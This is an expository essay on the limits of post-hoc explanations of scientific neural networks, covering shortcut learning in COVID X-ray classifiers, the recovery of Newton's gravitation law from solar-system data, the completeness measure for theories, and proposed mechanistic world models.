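Many researchers try to learn from a network by applying a method that explains its output after training, such as one that produces a heat map of the parts of an image that most affected the result. A model is reliable if its predictions match what happens, and an explanation is faithful if it correctly describes the model. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model doesn't justify any claim about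 the mechanism of the phenomenon, because neither property is tested against that mechanism.

Alex DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Heat maps highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the markers that show which side of the body is which. Swapping these markers between positive and negative images changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The heat maps accurately showed what the networks relied on, but they highlighted lungs and markers in the same way, so researchers had to use their knowledge of X-rays to tell a sign of disease from a shortcut.

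Testing a network at more hospitals wouldn't reveal that it relied on patients' position if staff everywhere positioned sick patients differently from healthy ones. The researchers would need an image of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one. They could edit an existing image or find a ward where staff position everyone alike, but they would have to suspect the shortcut already.

The gap remains even if there is no shortcut. Imagine a sealed box that takes two numbers, a and b, and returns a² − b². Inside, it squares each number and subtracts. A network might instead calculate

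(a + b)(a − b),

which gives the same answer for every input. A faithful explanation of the network would report a sum and a difference, although the box calculates neither.

Oh and Jin distinguish two readings of such an explanation. On the strong reading, it shows how the phenomenon actually works. They reject this because a scientist whose network happened to square and subtract would have exactly the same evidence, perfect predictions and a faithful explanation, as one whose network used the sum and difference. If she concluded that the box works like her network, she would be right only by luck. This objection doesn't apply to the weak reading, which claims only that the explanation describes a possible mechanism worth testing. The weak reading still needs outside support, such as a theory that makes the mechanism plausible or an experiment that could test it, to distinguish a serious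 candidate from an accident of the training data.

Their conclusion is narrower than it may sound, since they leave open how much outside evidence would be enough for the strong reading. Examining the values inside the box would help. With a = 5 and b = 3, a box that squares and subtracts holds 25 and 9, and forcing the 25 to 0 changes the output from 16 to −9. A box that multiplies the sum by the difference holds 8 and 2, and forcing either to 0 gives 0. The scientist could therefore use the faithful explanation to choose this experiment, but not to predict its result.

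Oh and Jin argue that if scientists allow only networks that have the right causal structure from the start, the designers have supplied that structure, not the network. Fixing the parts and connections also leaves open how each part does its job, unless the designers specify that too.

### Newton's law from thirty years of data

A study of the solar system shows how much a network can add to the structure researchers give it in advance. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 30 years of positions and velocities for 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals. They kept the next three years of data for validation.

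Their model is a graph network, which represents each body as a point and each pair of bodies as a line between two points. It works as follows:

1. For each of the 465 pairs, a small neural network takes the displacement between the bodies and one adjustable number for each body, and returns three numbers that act as a force.
2. The model adds up the forces on each body.
3. It divides the total by that body's adjustable number, which therefore acts as its mass, to get an acceleration.
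4. Training adjusts the neural network and the masses together to reduce the error in the accelerations.

The researchers then ran symbolic regression on 500 examples of the force between two bodies. It tried more than a hundred million formulas and gave the best score to

F = −G M₁M₂ **r** / r³,

where **r** is the displacement and r its length. This is Newton's law of gravitation, since **r**/r³ has magnitude 1/r². The first estimates of the masses were wrong by 9.1% on average. When the researchers put the formula in place of the neural network and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%.

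The formula also made better forecasts than the network it came from. The network's predicted orbits began to drift after several months, while the formula with the refitted masses was as accurate over three years as Newton's law with the correct masses.

The researchers had built in a great deal:

| Choice made in advance | What it supplied |
|---|---|
| Bodies act in pairs, and the effects add up | The way that forces combine |
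| Acceleration is force divided by one number per body | Newton's second law and a place for mass |
| The two forces in a pair are equal and opposite | Newton's third law |
| Only displacements count, and training rotates the data at random | No special place or direction in space |
| Spherical coordinates and logarithms | A convenient form for forces of very different sizes |
| Distance as a ready-made input, four arithmetic operations and a preference for short formulas | A search in which Newton's law is easy to find |

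*Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019), the forerunner of this work, had already noted that two functions in such a network correspond to force and to the sum of forces. The absence of a special direction constrains the force further. If a force depends only on two masses and the displacement between them, it must point along the line joining them, because nothing else picks out a direction.

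The third law helps to identify the masses because two bodies that exert equal and opposite forces on each other accelerate in inverse proportion to their masses. The Sun's acceleration towards Jupiter is about a thousandth of Jupiter's towards the Sun, so Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass. This works only if a body noticeably accelerates another, so the estimates were poor for bodies such as Mercury, Venus and the small moon Phoebe, which have little effect on the others.

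The data still had to supply the strength of gravity, the masses, and how the size of the force depends on mass and distance. Recovering these is a real result, and Lemos and colleagues say plainly that it depended on the assumptions. But it covers only the last step of Newton's achievement, not the laws of motion that made this step possible. The data also weren't raw observations. NASA's Horizons service calculates positions with a gravitational model fitted to observations, so known physics had already filled the gaps and removed much of the noise.

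The transformers trained on simulated orbits had almost none of this structure, and the search for a force law in their predictions returned nonsense. This suggests that the other study's success depended largely on its assumptions, although the two studies also used different data and allowed different operations in their searches.

*Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes checking whether a network has learned a concept researchers expect from discovering one they don't. Recovering Newton's law is checking, and researchers who already know the answer can more easily choose assumptions that help the model find it, even unintentionally. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson reported that their program had found laws of motion without prior knowledge of physics. Three years later Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer showed that the program's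 scoring rule had Newton's second law and a related set of equations built in.

Formula search has also produced a new formula. In 2020 Miles Cranmer and colleagues applied the method to a network trained on simulations of dark matter. The formula they found predicts how concentrated the dark matter is from the masses of nearby structures, and it did better than the network on data unlike the training data. The formula is compact, but physicists would still have to work out why it holds.

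### A yardstick for theories

Scientists can also use a predictor to measure how much their own theories miss, without looking inside it at all. A theory may forecast badly because it is a poor theory, or because the recorded facts don't determine the outcome. To separate the two, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, define

completeness = (E_naive − E_theory) / (E_naive − E_best),

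where E_naive is the error of a crude rule, E_theory that of the theory, and E_best the lowest error that any rule could achieve with the same inputs. Suppose these are 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15. The theory has reduced the error by 0.05 out of an achievable 0.10, so it is 50% complete. Measured against perfect forecasts, which nobody could make from these inputs, it would seem to have closed only a fifth of the gap.

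To estimate the lowest achievable error, the researchers use a lookup table that predicts the average answer to each question, which requires many answers per question. When there are fewer answers, a neural network can replace the table, but its error may be higher than the true minimum. If that minimum were really 0.10, the same theory would be only 33% complete.

In one of their data sets, 179 students said how much certain money they would accept in place of each of 50 lotteries. The results were:

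| Rule | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout (the naive rule) | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility, which allows for attitudes to risk | 99.67 | 11% |
| Prospect theory, which also allows for distorted probabilities | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

No rule could do much better than prospect theory from the prizes and probabilities alone, even though the theory's error looks large. Better forecasts would require other data, such as how each student valued other lotteries. By contrast, when people tried to invent random sequences of eight coin flips, the best theory of how they choose the last flip was only 24% complete, so most of the pattern in the earlier flips was still unexplained.

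A theory can also score well just by being flexible. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore adds a measure called restrictiveness, based on how well the theory fits randomly generated data. A theory that fits anything scores 0, and one that fits no better than a crude rule scores 1. Liang reports a score of 0.28 for prospect theory on lotteries with two outcomes, so much of its 95% may come from flexibility. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) also criticizes completeness for considering only the parameter values that fit best. Its alternative averages over all the values a theory allows, weighted by their probability, so a theory that fits badly at many of them scores lower.

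Neither measure identifies the mechanism. In the earlier two-variable example, predicting Y as 0.8X is 100% complete whichever variable is the cause. Performance on unfamiliar data is more informative. Liang describes work by Isaiah Andrews and colleagues in which machine-learning algorithms predicted better than economic models of risk within a single data set, but worse than them when trained on one set and tested on another. The economic models predicted better when the new set contained different lotteries. This is some evidence that they capture a regularity in how people choose, although a regularity can hold in new data without being the mechanism.

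### Networks built around mechanisms

Posner and colleagues want networks to learn in the form of an explanation, so that scientists don't have to extract one from a finished network. They propose "mechanistic world models" with three components. Variables describe the state of a system, and each has a type, such as a mass or a position. Mechanisms are reusable rules that apply to variables of given types. Bindings record which variables each mechanism applies to in a particular system. A single mechanism for gravity could apply to the Sun and the Earth through one binding, and to the Earth and the Moon through another.

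Training would minimise the sum of the prediction error, the complexity of the variables and mechanisms, and a penalty that is lower when different systems share mechanisms. Unlike ordinary training, this would favour a network that learns one law of gravitation over one that learns a separate rule for each planet.

Sharing mechanisms across systems can provide evidence that a single data set can't. Suppose again that Y = 0.8X + ε, where X has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.36. In a second environment X has variance 4 and nothing else is different. A model in which X causes Y has to change one number. A model in which Y causes X has to change all three of its numbers:

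| Model in which Y causes X | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of Y | 1 | 2.92 |
| Effect of Y on X | 0.8 | 1.10 |
| Variance of the noise | 0.36 | 0.49 |

A penalty on changes would therefore favour the correct direction, but this assumes that real changes tend to affect one mechanism at a time. If several mechanisms differ between the environments, the simplest description may be wrong. As Oh and Jin would point out, the designers have again supplied a premise about the world, but it is a general premise and they don't need to know the law in advance to supply it.

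Posner and colleagues present no experiments and say that no existing system has all the components, though several have some. COMET learns a library of modules and selects one for each object, but handles only interactions between pairs. SPARTAN learns which objects affect which, but does not learn reusable mechanisms. SPARTAN's technique has also simplified the internal circuits of networks with up to seven billion parameters. DreamCoder builds a library of short programs but needs symbolic inputs. NEO learns reusable changes, but they apply to a whole scene rather than to separate variables.

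The proposal is therefore a plan for research, supported mainly by what ordinary networks have failed to learn. Posner and colleagues accept that larger predictive networks might develop some of the same properties without special design. They also say that a fair comparison needs tasks whose variables and mechanisms researchers already know. Simulated solar systems are one possibility, since researchers could change a star's mass and check the forecasts for all its planets.
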